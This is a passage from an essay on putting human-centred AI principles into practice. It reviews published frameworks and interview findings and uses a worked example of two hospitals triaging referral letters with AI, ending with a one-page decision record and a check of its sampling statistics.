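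The available studies do not show which of these causes matters most. Van der Maden and colleagues recruited volunteers through professional networks, social media and conferences, so they may have attracted people who already cared about evaluation. They also relied on what participants said about their work. A company could learn more about the causes in its own case by reviewing its last few disputed decisions and asking what would have settled each one: a definition, a measurement, a decision from someone with authority, or more time before the release.

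### Xu's methodological framework

Xu, Gao and Dainoff (2025), in *An HCAI Methodological Framework (HCAI-MF)*, try to give teams a full method for putting human-centred principles into practice. Their framework has five parts:

- a hierarchy that leads from general goals to detailed requirements
- a catalogue of methods
- a process that covers a system from the first idea to monitoring after release
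- advice on how different professions can work together
- three levels at which to look at a design: one person with one AI system, many people and systems together, and the society around them

The hierarchy is the most useful part for a team with vague principles. It starts with the goal of enhancing people's abilities, then sets out eight principles: transparency, human control, ethical alignment, user experience, augmentation, safety, accountability and sustainability. Each principle leads to guidelines for a particular field, and each guideline to requirements that the team can measure. For example, the hospital could turn the principle "human control" into the guideline "staff can correct the AI", and then into a requirement that a tester can check, such as "the nurse can change any mark within ten seconds, before the hospital books an appointment".

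But the hierarchy does not determine which requirement a team should choose. Xu and colleagues allow each principle to lead to several guidelines and requirements, so the second hospital could also start from human control and arrive at "a manager sets the confidence level above which the AI decides". Both hospitals' requirements would be valid. The framework also does not rank the eight principles, so a team still has to decide what to do when accountability favours one design and safety another.

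It addresses the other causes unevenly. The process includes monitoring after release, which could help the second hospital notice that its nurse was reading fewer letters. For a conflict with business aims, Xu and colleagues suggest aligning human-centred AI with the organisation's goals and demonstrating its value in pilot projects. That works if the human-centred design is also profitable, but it offers little to someone who must argue for a safeguard that costs money and brings in none.

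Xu and colleagues describe the framework as conceptual. Their only detailed case is driving shared between a person and an automated car. They identified problems from published research and used the framework to derive general requirements, such as letting drivers reject the car's suggestions. They did not build a car or test one with drivers. The case shows that people familiar with the framework can use it to produce requirements, but not that those requirements are better than ones produced without it. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the field still needs measures of the framework's effectiveness.

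An experiment could supply some of this evidence. Several teams would receive the same brief, half using the framework and half their usual method. Independent testers would compare how many of each team's requirements they could measure, how many important failures the team had foreseen, and how well people performed with the finished system. The experiment should also record the hours each team spent. One of van der Maden and colleagues' interviewees complained of finding many academic frameworks that nobody had tested on products, and said that learning a new one often takes more effort than it seems to be worth.

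Van der Maden and colleagues recommend smaller changes to the way teams already work. For each part of a system, the team writes down the most likely failure, how to detect it and what to adjust in response. The team then changes one thing at a time to see which change made the difference. This takes less work and deals directly with results that nobody knows how to use. But it also has not been tested in a controlled study, since the advice comes from interviews and earlier research. Like Xu's framework, it does not settle disputes about values.

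### How much to leave open

In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that human-centred aims "resist universal solutions" because the best course depends on who is asked and how ideas such as harm and benefit are measured. Their list of stakeholders includes data workers, developers, users and people affected indirectly. For example, when a doctor uses a language model to take notes, its mistakes can affect the patient, who never uses it.

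There is a good case for principles that leave the details open. A rule that a person must approve every decision might suit referral letters but would make a spam filter useless. Requiring the same accuracy of a medical system and a film recommender would be either dangerous or wasteful. If a central authority fixed every detail, the nurse and the patients would also have less say in a system that affects them.

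A team may use the same openness to excuse a failure. If the second hospital can decide after the trial that "human control" meant the manager's control all along, no result could show that it broke its promise. Ziems and colleagues suggest looking for indirectly affected people who have little say in the design or are most likely to suffer harm, but they offer no formula for choosing who should have priority. A supplier could therefore consult three satisfied managers and claim to have listened to stakeholders.

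Two hospitals may reasonably choose different definitions and thresholds within the law, but each should keep to its choices throughout the trial. If a hospital discovers that a choice was a mistake, it can openly change it and test again, but it should still report how the system performed by the original standard.

### A one-page record

A short record, written before the trial, makes it possible to hold a team to its choices. Some companies already do something similar. Six of the 19 people interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues described documenting their evaluation methods for later use. One team wrote cards that standardised the definition of each measure across its products, and kept a record of why it had chosen them. The following version also records who gains and loses. The two hospitals might fill it in like this:

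| Entry | Nurse reads every letter | AI decides the letters it is surest of |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | The AI helps a nurse, who is responsible for every mark | The hospital gets more marks right and uses the nurse's time where it helps most |
| People affected | Patients, the nurse, family doctors and specialists | The same people, with a separate entry for patients whose letters nobody reads |
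| Measures | Right marks, missed urgent letters, and the share of planted errors that the nurse catches | Right marks, and missed urgent letters in a random tenth of those the AI decides, which a specialist rereads |
| Threshold and consequence | If the nurse catches fewer than 90% of planted urgent letters that the AI marked routine, she gets fewer letters and the hospital retests | If the AI misses more than 1% of urgent letters, the nurse goes back to reading them all |
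| Conflict settled | A person reads every letter, at a cost of 11 right marks and 23 hours per 1,000 | The hospital gains those marks and hours, but nobody reads 700 of the letters when they arrive |
| Who decided | Head of nursing, after consulting nurses and patients, with any objections attached | Medical director, after consulting the same groups, with any objections attached |
| Next review | In six months, or after any change to the software | Every month, after any change to the software, or if the AI's share of letters leaves the range of 65% to 75% |

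Teams are most likely to leave out the entry on conflicts, because it requires them to admit that somebody loses. It is also the most useful entry to an outsider. If the team writes that nobody looks at most of the letters, instead of "We balance efficiency with human oversight", a patient can object, ask for a human reader or decide that a shorter wait is worth it.

A reader can also check whether the entries are consistent with one another, and the second hospital's are not. If one letter in five is urgent, a random tenth of 700 letters will contain about 14 urgent ones. To show with 95% confidence that the AI misses fewer than 1% of urgent letters, the specialist would have to reread about 300 urgent ones without finding a miss. At this rate, the hospital would have to process about 15,000 letters first. It should either have the specialist reread many more letters at the start or admit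 that it does not yet know whether the system meets its threshold.
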